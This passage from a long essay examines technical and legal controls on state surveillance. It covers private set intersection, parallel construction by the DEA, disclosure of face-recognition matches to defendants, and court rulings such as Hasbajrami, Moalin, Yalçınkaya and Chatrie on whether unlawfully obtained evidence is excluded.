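Any agency can also stop the process. If 4,000 codes appeared on all three lists, the warrant would probably be flawed, and one agency could delete its temporary key before anyone decrypted the codes. In tests with 150,000 records, the original program took almost two hours. By 2016 Segal and colleagues had reduced this to 10.5 minutes.

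They also applied the method to contact chaining, which means tracing a suspect's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, and so on. If each person phones 30 others, three steps reach about 27,000 people. A call to a popular pizza restaurant can add everyone else who recently ordered from it. Their program collected 27,000 encrypted records in under two minutes. Police could then compare these with another list and decrypt only the records that appear on both.

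This would work less well for the station cameras. Two records of the same phone contain the same number, but two pictures of the same face always differ a little, so the software has to accept near matches. The roughly 100 false matches a day would be decrypted along with the real one.

The method also protects only people who are not on the list. If someone at the security service adds the drug squad's suspects to the watchlist, the system will find them as efficiently as it finds bombers. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced a plan to compare photos uploaded to iCloud with a list of known child-abuse images. The plan used private set intersection, and Apple would have learned nothing about an account until it reached about 30 matches. Critics said a government could demand that Apple add other images, such as protest posters. Apple said it would refuse, but it postponed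 the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

Browsers do use related methods to check whether a password has leaked without revealing the password. The police version remains a research prototype.

### Who can still get round the controls

The controls restrain some people much better than others:

| Control | Outsider | Curious employee | Agency | Government | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
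| Data stays on phones | Mostly | Yes | Unless it seizes the phone | Until it can force an update | Exposure notification; Google location histories |
| Deletion and key destruction | Afterwards | Afterwards | Unless it kept a copy | For past data only | Common |
| Purpose checks | A little | If their role doesn't fit | No | No | Some company databases |
| Labels on derived data | A little | Partly | No, it can change them | No | Meta; prototypes for AI agents |
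| Tamper-evident logs | May reveal a break-in | May expose them | If an outsider checks | Rarely | Web certificates; prototypes for surveillance |
| Several key holders | Yes | Yes | If the others are independent | Unless it controls enough of them | Internet address directory; prototypes for surveillance |
| Private set intersection | Yes | Yes | If others check the lists | Unless it controls the lists and enough keys | Password checks; prototypes for surveillance |

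Critics often object that whoever runs a system can change it. The agency's engineers can switch off deletion, add names to the watchlist or install a second server that keeps everything. An officer can photograph the screen. No software can stop someone who has lawfully seen a match from telling a colleague about it.

In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford answered several versions of this objection. Some researchers told them that agencies would never accept such limits, or would set them so high that they could decrypt everything. Feigenbaum and Ford replied that this reasonably described how surveillance works now, but that it doesn't have to work this way. They hoped that courts rejecting evidence from warrantless searches would give agencies a reason to want better tools.

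Other critics feared that officials would exaggerate what the research had shown. For example, if a cryptographer proved that police can compare three lists of phones privately, a minister might announce that mass surveillance no longer threatens privacy. Feigenbaum and Ford accepted this risk. They also accepted that agencies able to search phone records privately might resist new networks that create no such records. They still thought the work worthwhile because governments will go on collecting the data either way.

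In return for helping, Feigenbaum and Ford wanted agencies to use publicly designed, open-source tools and to prove that they were running them. "We would sign that contract if they would," they wrote. An agency that publishes its code can still run different code, so outsiders would also have to inspect the working system. The proposal therefore needs some of the supervision that engineers hoped to avoid.

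A better defence of technical controls is that they make misuse harder and more visible. A detective can ask for a favour in a two-minute phone call, but an agency that wants to rebuild a camera system needs a budget and several engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. Officers also have less information to pass on. If the cameras delete everything except matches, officers see about 101 alerts a day instead of a million passages, and the drug sale is almost certainly not among them.

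A system that deletes all non-matches protects a man who hands over a pistol for a planned murder as much as it protects a drug dealer. It would also destroy film of a bomber's accomplice whom investigators had not yet identified. The engineers could keep 30 days of encrypted footage and give one of the keys to a judge, so that police could search it for the accomplice or the man with the pistol. But the drug squad could then apply to the judge too, and the judge would need a law specifying which crimes were serious enough to justify a search.

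## Do defendants learn where a lead came from?

A law listing the crimes serious enough to justify a search does not help the man on the concourse if nobody tells his lawyer about the footage. If the drug squad uses parallel construction to hide the security service's tip, his lawyer can challenge the stop described in the police report but has no reason to ask about cameras.

Most of what outsiders know about this practice comes from American drug cases.

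### The Special Operations Division

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) created its Special Operations Division in 1994 to investigate foreign drug cartels. By 2013 the division worked with about two dozen agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, and its several hundred employees also dealt with domestic drug crime, according to The Week's *The DEA is secretly spying on you, too*.

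That August, Reuters journalists Shiffman and Cooke (2013) reported in *U.S. directs agents to cover up program used to investigate Americans* that the division gave police across the country tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a huge database of phone records. Police used the tips to start criminal investigations, few of which involved national security. The journalists had seen documents directing agents to conceal from defence lawyers, and sometimes from prosecutors and judges, how these cases began. Reuters then found that the US tax agency's manual had contained similar instructions in 2005 and 2006. Under those instructions, according to Reuters as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, tax agents were to leave the division's tips out of affidavits, court proceedings and investigative files.

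Nancy Gertner, a federal judge until 2011, said she had never heard of anything like it. She found it more troubling than the NSA's collection of phone records, which was at least meant to stop terrorists. The blog emptywheel, in *About the Reuters DEA Special Operations Division Story*, objected that the division was "neither new nor secret". That is true, but a defendant needs to know whether the division supplied the tip in his own case.

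MuckRock's *DEA teaches agents to recreate evidence chains to hide methods* describes some of the agency's training material, which the DEA later released to the journalist CJ Ciaramella. The agency wrote a module called "Handling Sensitive Information" in 2007 for new analysts and field offices. Its trainers worried mainly that open trials would expose secret sources, though one version also gave "Americans don't like it" as a reason for keeping intelligence methods out of court.

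These documents are milder than the ones Reuters saw. They describe a separate team of prosecutors who review classified evidence with the judge, so that the trial prosecutor sees as little of it as possible. They also instruct officers not to lie under oath about a tip and to warn the prosecutor if the subject might come up. A judge could still learn about the source under this arrangement, but might never find out under the instructions Reuters described, which barred agents from mentioning it in affidavits or testimony. The DEA blacked out much of the material, and the released pages do not show which version agents followed.

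### Ninety-five court files

Human Rights Watch investigated parallel construction from April 2016 to October 2017. Its researchers studied records from 95 federal and state cases and interviewed 24 defence lawyers, current and former officials, and other experts. They concluded that agencies probably use the practice "frequently and possibly even daily", and sometimes for fairly minor offences.

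They found signs of it well beyond the DEA. They searched published rulings for police slang for a traffic stop made at another agency's request, and found requests from the FBI, immigration investigators and the federal firearms bureau. The FBI had also made local police departments sign agreements to find independent evidence, to conceal their use of devices that imitate phone masts. Several inspectors general had reported that from 2003 an FBI team passed on leads from Stellar Wind, a secret NSA programme, without telling colleagues that the leads came from the NSA.

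The 95 cases are good evidence that the practice exists in many agencies, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers found them through defence lawyers, news reports, a civil-liberties group and database searches, so they are not a random sample, and in some of them the lawyers only suspected a hidden source. When an agency successfully conceals a source, the court file contains no trace of it. The researchers also sent records requests to 22 agencies, but many had not given a final answer when the report went to press, and the Justice Department declined an interview.

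The word "daily" came originally from an anonymous DEA official who spoke to Reuters, and it could mean very different numbers of cases. One case a day nationwide would make 365 a year, about 2 per cent of the roughly 20,000 people whom federal courts sentence for drug trafficking annually. One a day in each of the DEA's 20 or so field divisions would make about 7,300, more than a third of that total.

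### Why the government says this is lawful

Officials have a sensible reason to keep the source of a lead secret. If a trial reveals that the NSA can read messages on a certain network, traffickers will stop using it. The intelligence agencies would then have good reason to stop sending tips. They were discussing this problem in 1976, and a 1983 document proposed helping drug agencies develop their own evidence to "build a firebreak" between the trial and the secret source.

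The legal defence of concealing a lead's source combines several established rules. American courts have long let police withhold informants' names. An officer applying for a warrant does not have to tell the judge everything the police know. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is lawful if the officer has good grounds to believe the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's real motive. The independent-source rule may allow a court to admit evidence that police also obtained lawfully.

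The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, accepted much of this in *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019). It saw "nothing inherently inappropriate" in obtaining the same evidence a second time by ordinary means, which it compared to checking a confidential tip.

A surveillance lead is only partly comparable to a tip. An informant who repeats what a neighbour told him has not searched anyone, but a surveillance programme may have involved an unlawful search. A judge who does not know about that search cannot decide whether a later one was independent of it.

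Suppose a suspect's phone bill lists 200 numbers. A secret analysis picks out one of them, so an agent demands the records for that number with an ordinary subpoena. The subpoena is valid and the records are accurate, and a court might well allow the evidence after hearing both sides. But Human Rights Watch objects that officials take over the judge's job when they decide among themselves whether the evidence can be used.

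Defence lawyers who suspect a hidden source can ask about it, but they rarely learn much. Human Rights Watch found prosecutors replying that the defendant was only speculating, which means he needs evidence of the source before he can get the prosecution to disclose any. Prosecutors also replied that the NSA was not part of the prosecution team, so nobody had to check its files.

### Hemisphere and the DEA's phone records

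The inspector general's office examined three programmes that used large stores of phone or purchase records. None depended on an emergency. The DEA used its power to demand, without a judge's approval, records relevant to a drug investigation.

Under the oldest programme, the DEA spent two decades collecting records of calls from the United States to countries it associated with drugs. It collected records of every such call carried by the companies it approached, without a particular suspect in mind. It used the data "on an unknown number of occasions" to help other federal agencies with investigations that had no apparent connection to drugs. The Justice Department suspended the collection in 2013.

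Hemisphere, which began in 2007, left more than 15 years of long-distance and international call records with a phone company that press reports identified as AT&T. When police sent a subpoena for a number, the company's analysts reported whom that phone had been in contact with, often within 48 hours. Other companies took one to three months. One DEA analyst said Hemisphere was about 80 per cent accurate in picking out relevant numbers, but the office could not confirm that figure.

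The DEA had blacked out much of the chapter on Hemisphere, and the office published a fuller version only in March 2025. It shows that users had instructions to keep Hemisphere reports out of official files and court documents. The DEA's lawyers looked at the programme's legality several times but never completed a formal assessment. In 2011 the FBI stopped its own staff from receiving one kind of mobile-phone data through Hemisphere because of legal doubts, but the DEA kept accepting it.

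The office objected to hiding sources from prosecutors. American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that helps it, and they cannot do so if agents keep that evidence from them. The DEA denied using parallel construction in this way, but in its training materials for the older phone programme it stated that agents could not share the results with prosecutors, which the office called troubling. The office also said that checking the DEA's denial was "beyond the scope of this review", so it left open the most important factual question about the practice, whether agents used it to hide sources from prosecutors.

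Secrecy also protected weak legal theories from challenge. From 2008 to 2013 the DEA used subpoenas to collect customer records from sellers of a product or service the report does not name, and checked the buyers against police databases. In 2013 one of the agency's lawyers thought the subpoenas "would be quashed" if anyone contested them in the federal appeals court for the western states. The sellers could have contested them, but customers who became suspects did not know the programme existed.

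The office recommended a full review of parallel construction and clearer training to explain that the practice does not override the duty to disclose evidence. The department and the DEA agreed to all 16 of the office's recommendations.

### Five years without Section 702 notices

The DEA could argue that no statute specifically required it to tell defendants about its phone records. Congress did require the government to tell defendants about Section 702 surveillance, but the government still did not tell them.

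When lawyers, journalists and campaigners challenged Section 702, which dates from 2008, the government told the Supreme Court that criminal defendants would receive notice of the surveillance and could contest it themselves. In February 2013 the Court dismissed the case, *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, because the challengers could not prove that anyone had monitored them. The government's chief advocate in the Supreme Court then learned that prosecutors had not been giving defendants this notice. The Justice Department changed its policy, and the first defendant received notice that October.

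By then, Mohamed Mohamud had been convicted of trying to bomb a Christmas tree lighting in Oregon. Prosecutors had told him about surveillance under an individual FISA order, but not that earlier Section 702 collection had contributed to it. They explained that the Justice Department "had not considered the particular question" of whether evidence from one kind of surveillance could derive from the other. His lawyers replied that this explanation "strains credulity", since courts had been excluding derivative evidence for decades.

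Agron Hasbajrami pleaded guilty when he knew only about surveillance under an individual order. After he received a later notice, Judge John Gleeson called the earlier one misleading and let him withdraw his plea. Hasbajrami could then contest searches he had not known about, which a court eventually found unconstitutional.

These failures may have come from a narrow reading of the word "derived" rather than an intent to hide the surveillance. But they show that a duty to disclose achieves little when the officials bound by it also decide in private whether it applies. Human Rights Watch reported that officials did not think they had to give any notice of surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which governs much American spying abroad.

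### Britain's open ban

British law openly reaches a similar result. Section 56 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally bars intercepted messages and calls from legal proceedings. It also prohibits evidence or questions suggesting that an interception took place. Police may use the intercept to decide whom to follow or where to search, but they must prove the case with other evidence.

A British defendant may therefore learn as little as an American one. The difference is that Parliament debated and published the rule, so every defence lawyer knows a case may have begun with an intercept. The ban also applies to both sides, so a prosecutor can't play a damaging phone call to the jury and the defendant can't demand one that might clear him.

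Under the Act, the prosecutor and the judge are meant to protect the defendant. An official may show the intercept to the prosecutor, who has a duty to keep the trial fair. In exceptional circumstances, a judge may order disclosure to the judge alone, and may direct the prosecutor to admit a fact the defence needs, as long as the admission doesn't reveal the interception. If that isn't enough to make the trial fair, the prosecutor may have to drop the case. This is better than the DEA training that kept results from prosecutors, but the defendant still has to rely on the prosecutor, his opponent, to notice what would help him.

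Section 56 also leaves some surveillance evidence admissible. In 2021 the English Court of Appeal allowed messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, as evidence because French police had taken them from storage on the phones rather than intercepting them in transmission. Footage from the station cameras is not an intercepted communication either, so a British prosecutor could use it if no other rule prevented it.

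### Face matches that police reports leave out

Police reports often omit the use of face recognition, even though the technology is much less secret than an NSA intercept and companies advertise it. In 2024 The Washington Post examined records from more than 1,000 investigations and found that officers seldom told defendants about the software. Some reports said only that police had identified the suspect "through investigative means".

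The leading case on disclosure began with an armed robbery in West New York, New Jersey, in November 2019. The state's intelligence centre ran an image of the robber through face-recognition software, found no match, and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York City police, where an officer took his own still from the video and returned a "possible match", Francisco Arteaga. Detectives placed Arteaga's photograph among five others, and two shop employees picked him out, although one of them had not been there during the robbery.

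Arteaga's lawyers found out about the software and asked for 13 items, including its name, error rates and source code, the edited versions of the image, and the qualifications of the person who ran the search. The trial judge refused most of them. In her view the software had produced "nothing more than a photograph", and the employees' identifications had justified the arrest.

An appeals court reversed the trial judge's decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). The judges reasoned that if the software had matched the wrong man, the real robber would not have been among the photographs shown to the witnesses. They added that the list of other candidates might point to a different suspect. The court rejected the argument that the New York police were outsiders whose files the defence should subpoena for itself. Because the police had run the search for the prosecution,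 the court treated them as part of the prosecution's team. Defendants usually lose that argument when the outside agency is the NSA.

The victory did not help Arteaga much. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not supply the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. Another prisoner thanked him for the ruling, which was getting that prisoner released. But Tamar Lerer, who runs the forensic science unit at the state public defender's office, said prosecutors were still failing to hand over the information in other cases.

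In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the rule and gave it a firmer legal basis in *State v. Tybear Miles*, a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting identified a man in nearby camera footage by his nickname and gave police the man's Instagram account. An officer ran the profile picture through face-recognition software, which returned Miles among several possible matches. One search ranked him eighth out of ten.

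New Jersey prosecutors argued in their brief that the search was irrelevant because the informant "would have inevitably led" police to the same witnesses. An association of police chiefs added in a 2025 brief that the software had played only a minimal role and that the state did not plan to mention it at trial. The judges unanimously disagreed. They held that the defence must learn which tools the police used and how, and that in most cases this is "the minimum necessary" for a fair trial. To get source code or other trade secrets, a defendant must first show a particular need for them.

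Their opinion also cites Michael King, a biometrics expert, who said that police may set the cut-off low to ensure a full list of candidates. A list of ten names may therefore give a detective very little information, and a report that mentions only one of them can make the result look much stronger than it was.

Nobody seemed sure where the search results in Miles's case came from. The officer had used a face-recognition system belonging to a regional branch of the High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas programme, the same federal grant programme that housed Hemisphere. The state police found no record of a request. A court can order prosecutors to disclose a search, but they may have nothing to disclose if no one kept a proper record.

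Few places have passed laws requiring agencies to tell defendants where a lead came from. Washington State requires agencies to tell defendants before trial if they used face recognition on them, and Maryland passed a disclosure rule in 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described face recognition as largely unregulated in New Jersey and nationally.

The Inquirer also counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide after misidentifications, while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. Both figures are minimums, since they leave out anyone who never learned about the software. They also exclude every correct match that police concealed.

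A federal ruling from Kentucky may change how police use face matches. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the case when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a judge let him sue the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Careful detectives will respond by looking for more evidence, but others might leave the match out of the report and cite only a witness's identification, so the ruling will work best where police also have to disclose the match.

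### Who should be told?

Human Rights Watch wants the government to ban parallel construction, and Congress to require complete disclosure of how each criminal investigation began. Special procedures would cover classified information and informants whose lives might be in danger. Disclosure seems plainly right for face recognition, because the defence needs to know that police used the software and the police lose very little by saying so.

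Disclosure is harder when a lead came from an intelligence source. If a judge orders it, the government can ask for a protective order, drop the charges that depend on the source, or abandon the whole case. Each option has drawbacks, and a violent trafficker might go free to keep a lawful programme secret. A workable rule could require officers to record the true origin of every lead and give that record to the prosecutor. Where secrecy mattered, a judge would decide how much the defendant could see.

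A judge who hears only from the government may miss the weak points in its case, so some reformers want a security-cleared advocate to argue the defendant's side in private. Britain uses special advocates in some national-security cases. They can challenge secret evidence, for example by asking whether the station software had a high error rate. But once they have seen the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they are protecting, so they couldn't ask the man whether he had a twin brother.

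American courts have been reluctant to let even security-cleared defense lawyers see secret surveillance papers. In 2014 a trial judge ordered prosecutors to show such papers to the cleared lawyers of Adel Daoud, who was accused of trying to bomb a Chicago bar. An appeals court reversed the order because the judge had not first reviewed the papers alone, as FISA requires.

An advocate also needs a case to argue. Daoud's lawyers knew about the surveillance because the government had given notice of it. If the police file starts with a traffic stop and omits the surveillance that led to it, nobody will appoint an advocate. If the defendant pleads guilty early, the advocate may have no time to read anything. The duty to record a lead's origin therefore matters more than the choice of who reviews it. Officers could still lie in the record, but falsifying a document is a much clearer offence than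 leaving something out.

### How to count the hidden cases

To find out how common concealment is, an investigator would have to start with the tips and follow them into court. More interviews with defence lawyers would not answer the question, because the lawyers don't know either. Some of the records needed to trace the tips exist. Every Hemisphere subpoena from the DEA carried a case number and a target phone number, and the request form for the DEA's older phone programme also identified the officer who made the request.

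An inspector general could draw 400 of these requests at random from closed prosecutions and check whether the prosecutor, the judge and the defence each learned of the source. If the defence had not been told in 100 of them, the share among all such requests would probably be between about 21 and 29 per cent. The inspector general would also have to count how many of the undisclosed sources prosecutors were legally required to reveal, since some concealment is legal. For face recognition, an auditor could compare the software's search logs with the police reports in the same cases.

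The Special Operations Division's other tips would need a similar check against its own files. A phone call like the one about the man on the concourse might not appear in any of these records, so even a careful audit would give only a minimum count.

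## Do courts exclude the evidence when they find a breach?

Hidden surveillance sometimes comes to light through a leak, a late notice from prosecutors or a persistent defence lawyer. A judge may then rule that the authorities broke the law, but in several of the best-known cases the defendant stayed in prison despite such a ruling.

### Searching Agron Hasbajrami's emails

The FBI arrested Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, at a New York airport in September 2011. Prosecutors said he was on his way to Pakistan to join a terrorist group and fight American forces. The late notice let him withdraw his guilty plea, and he then pleaded guilty again on terms that allowed him to appeal.

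The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled in 2019 that the government had lawfully collected most of the defendant's emails because it was watching the foreigners he wrote to. But the judges thought that searching the stored emails for information about him was a separate intrusion, which also had to be reasonable. At the hearing, the government would not say whether it had run any such searches, so the judges sent the case back for a trial judge to find out. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group that supported the defendant in court, says there had been dozens.

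In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, the trial judge, DeArcy Hall (2025), held that the FBI had needed a warrant for its searches. She relied on the rule that police may take a mobile phone from someone they arrest but need a warrant to look through it. The government argued that foreign-intelligence work is exempt. She accepted that it is exempt where a warrant would get in the way, but the FBI had searched for months and the government never explained how a warrant would have slowed it down.

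She signed the classified opinion on 2 December 2024. The public saw a redacted version only on 21 January 2025, as the citation in FourthAmendment.com's *Sec. 702 FISA searches require a warrant* confirms. That is why the ACLU calls it a January ruling. The Congressional Research Service dates it to February 2025, which matches neither date.

DeArcy Hall then admitted the evidence because the agents had followed procedures that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved, and in 2011 they could not have known that a judge would later require a warrant. The Intercept (2025) described the ruling as good news for civil-liberties campaigners but no help to Hasbajrami.

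Hasbajrami's lawyers made two arguments against applying the good-faith exception. The first was that FISA has its own suppression rule, but Judge DeArcy Hall said that rule covers breaches of the Act's standards, and Hasbajrami was complaining of a breach of the constitution. Oddly, he might have had a stronger remedy if the FBI had broken only the statute. The second was that a government which had misled the court should not get credit for good faith. DeArcy Hall answered that only the beliefs of the agents who ran the searches mattered. On that view, prosecutors do not risk losing the evidence by hiding surveillance from a defendant.

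Some lawyers think there was no breach. Croner (2025), in *EDNY Opinion in Hasbajrami Undermines FISA 702*, argues that the judge applied the rules of ordinary policing to intelligence work, and that every search already had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The Second Circuit heard Hasbajrami's second appeal on 28 April 2026.

### A taxi driver's phone number

The FBI investigated Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, after the September 11 attacks, found no link to terrorism, and closed the file in 2003. It reopened the investigation in 2007 after a tip from the NSA, which was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and had connected his number to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. Agents then got a FISA order to tap his phone. In February 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of conspiring to send the group a total of about $10,900.

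That June, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the bulk collection. Officials defended it to Congress by citing Moalin's case as a success, which is how the four men learned that the collection had played any part in their case.

In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the NSA's phone records programme had collected far more than Congress had authorised, and said the programme may well have been unconstitutional. But it upheld the convictions because the judges had read the classified file and were satisfied that the phone records had not tainted the wiretap evidence. They wrote that any different impression officials may have given the public did not match the file.

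Officials had praised the programme for catching Moalin, but the court found that it had contributed too little to justify excluding the evidence. The judges may be right, because a tip can start an investigation without supplying the facts in a later wiretap application. But the defence could not test this finding because its lawyers never saw the file.

Moalin did win a protection for other defendants, because the court said the constitution requires prosecutors to tell a defendant when they intend to use evidence derived from foreign-intelligence surveillance. But it decided that a lack of notice would have made no difference in his own case.

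### The Navy searches Washington State

*United States v. Dreyer* is probably the nearest real case to the station cameras, although it involved no declared emergency. In 2011 a Naval Criminal Investigative Service agent in Georgia used software to look for any computer in Washington State that was sharing known images of child abuse. The service investigates crimes connected with the Navy, and American law generally keeps the military out of civilian policing, but the agent did not try to limit his search to sailors. He found Michael Dreyer, a civilian, and the service passed the lead to the local police, who searched Dreyer's home and found more images.

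In 2014 a Ninth Circuit panel suppressed the evidence. The judges had seen other cases of the same kind and thought the Navy would continue the practice until a court imposed consequences. Judge Marsha Berzon, who later wrote the *Moalin* opinion, wrote the panel's opinion.

A larger group of the court's judges reheard the case in 2015 and reversed the result. They agreed that the agent had broken the rules, but blamed confusion inside the military about what the rules allowed. The government had begun to correct this confusion, and the judges thought it should have the chance to finish before a court resorted to excluding evidence.

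The decision not to exclude the evidence has some merit. Exclusion would have freed a man who had child-abuse images on his computer, in order to deter breaches that the Navy said it was already working to prevent. But the panel's case for exclusion also had merit, since the Navy had had earlier chances to fix the problem. The decision also rewards an agency for badly written rules, because confusion among its agents makes their breaches easier to excuse.

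### Irish police and the EU court's warnings

Graham Dwyer's phone records helped to convict him of murdering Elaine O'Hara in 2012 by linking him to phones he had kept secret. Police obtained the records in 2013 under an Irish law that carried out an EU directive requiring Ireland to keep everyone's data. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in April 2014. Ireland's Supreme Court applied the test from *JC* and dismissed Dwyer's appeal in July 2024. It is hard to see how officers in 2013 could have known they were doing anything wrong.

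The result is harder to justify in Caolan Smyth's case, which the same court had decided the month before. The shooting in his case took place in May 2017. By then the Court of Justice had struck down the directive and had ruled, in December 2016, that countries could not require blanket retention to fight crime. The Irish statute was still in force, and the judges accepted that police could rely on it. Officers can hardly be expected to read the Court of Justice's judgments and decide which Irish laws to ignore. But the government's lawyers can be expected to read them, and Ireland still left the law in place until the EU court's ruling in Dwyer's own case in 2022. A government has little reason to change a doubtful law quickly if police may rely on it for as long as it stands.

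### ByLock and the 2016 coup attempt

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government, and more than 250 people died. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. It declared a state of emergency and told the Council of Europe that it was suspending some of its human-rights obligations.

Turkey's intelligence service already had data from the servers of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that it said Gülen's followers used. It had obtained the data under its intelligence powers, without a court order. A judge approved an examination of the data only after the service had handed it to prosecutors. The authorities identified about 100,000 users. Turkish courts treated use of the app as enough to prove membership of an armed terrorist organisation, a crime that carries years in prison.

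A list of this kind is bound to contain mistakes. In December 2017, prosecutors in Ankara acknowledged that more than 11,000 phone numbers had been linked to ByLock only because other apps had redirected the phones to its servers without their users' knowledge.

A court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to six years and three months in prison. The decisive evidence was his use of ByLock. The court also mentioned his account at a bank connected to the movement and his membership of a trade union, both legal at the time.

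In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found three violations. It held by 11 votes to 6 that Turkey had punished Yalçınkaya without a proper basis in law. Turkish law required proof that a member knew what the organisation was and meant to join it, but the Turkish courts had inferred this almost automatically from his use of the ByLock messaging app. The Grand Chamber also held, by 16 votes to 1, that his trial was unfair because he had never received the raw data and the courts had not properly answered his request for an independent examination or his doubts about whether the intelligence service had kept the data intact. The judges unanimously found that using his union membership against him breached his freedom of association.

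The emergency did not justify the convictions. A state may never suspend the ban on punishment without law, even in wartime, and the Grand Chamber did not think the crisis had made the limits on the applicant's defence necessary.

But the Strasbourg court did not tell Turkey to exclude the ByLock data. The judges accepted that electronic evidence can be important against a secretive organisation and left its admissibility to the Turkish courts. They thought the best remedy for Yalçınkaya would be a new trial, if he asked for one. About 8,500 similar applications were waiting in Strasbourg, so they also told Turkey to address the problem beyond his case.

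Yalçınkaya got his new trial, but in September 2024 the court in Kayseri convicted him again and imposed the same sentence. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found the same failings in the cases of 239 more people.

The Strasbourg approach identified the injustice well. A court that asked only whether the intelligence service had broken a collection rule might have missed the worst part, which was what Turkish judges inferred from a name on a list. The approach was weaker on remedy, because the retrial went back to the courts that had made the mistake.

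### What *Chatrie* changes

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones near a place at a certain time. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

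The Fourth Circuit appeals court split evenly over whether the police had carried out a search, and upheld the lower court's result in a single sentence. According to Bloomberg Government's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Geofence Warrant, but Can’t Agree Why*, all 14 judges who voted to uphold it agreed that the evidence was admissible because the police had acted in good faith. The law firm Venable's summary, *Fourth Circuit Dodges Constitutionality of Geofence Warrants* (2025), reports that the one dissenter, Judge Roger Gregory, would have excluded the evidence.

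In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that police carry out a search when they obtain someone's phone location history, even if the history covers only two hours and a company already holds it. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid and whether the good-faith exception still applies.

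The ruling therefore widens what counts as a search but does not change the remedy. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, put Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence suppressed at "virtually zero". NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also expects him to lose on good faith. Timothy Carpenter likewise won a landmark Supreme Court ruling on phone location records in 2018, but a year later an appeals court upheld his conviction on good-faith grounds. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit went further than the Supreme Court has and held that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional, but it still admitted the evidence. The Supreme Court refused to hear that case in November 2025, according to Chatrie's *Reply Brief* (2025).

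The opinion might help the man on the concourse a little. Kagan worried that police could look up, with almost no effort, where anyone had been. The man's lawyer could raise the same concern about running a face through a month of station footage. But station cameras don't track people home or to the doctor, as phone location data does.

### Well-known cases give no rate

None of these defendants has yet avoided conviction through the exclusion of evidence, but their cases don't show how often courts exclude it. The cases are well known partly because judges found a breach and then declined to exclude the evidence, so any list of them will underrepresent exclusion. When a trial judge suppresses the main evidence, the prosecution often drops the charges right away, and no appeals court writes an opinion.

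Courts sometimes exclude evidence obtained with secret technology. In 2016 a Maryland appeals court upheld the suppression of a gun that Baltimore police had found after locating a suspect, Kerron Andrews, with a device that imitates a phone mast. The police had an order from a judge, but their application had not made clear what the device did, so they could not claim to have relied on the judge's approval. The same year a federal judge in New York excluded drugs that DEA agents had found by using a similar device without a warrant.

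The cases do support the narrower conclusion that the good-faith exception is only part of the problem. If Congress abolished it, Hasbajrami would have a much better appeal, but Moalin would still lose because the judges saw no link between the phone records and the trial evidence. Dreyer lost because the judges trusted the Navy to reform. A supporter of exclusion would have to change several doctrines, each with a respectable argument behind it.

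The crimes were also serious: murder, attempted murder, armed robbery, support for terrorism, and sharing images of child abuse. Yalçınkaya's case is the exception, since it is not clear that he did anything wrong. A judge who weighs exclusion against the harm it would do to the public will find that harm great in such cases. It would be smaller for a minor drug sale, so the man on the concourse might do better than Dreyer did. Appeals courts have had few chances to decide this, since a small-time dealer who is offered a short sentence rarely spends years on a constitutional appeal.

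### Does the ruling at least bind the police next time?

Defenders of these decisions say they should not be judged by what happens to the defendant, because a court that finds a breach tells every officer what the law is. An officer who does the same thing afterwards can no longer claim good faith. When the Supreme Court created the good-faith exception in 1984, it told judges they could rule on the search before considering good faith, "to guide future action by law enforcement officers and magistrates". Kagan quoted this in *Chatrie* to answer Alito's complaint that the decision would change nothing for the man who brought the case.

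This argument is good when the ruling comes from a court that everyone has to follow. American police who want phone location history now know that obtaining it counts as a search. Ireland's parliament passed a new data-retention law within months of the EU court's ruling in Dwyer's case, so his challenge changed the law for other people, although it did not help him.

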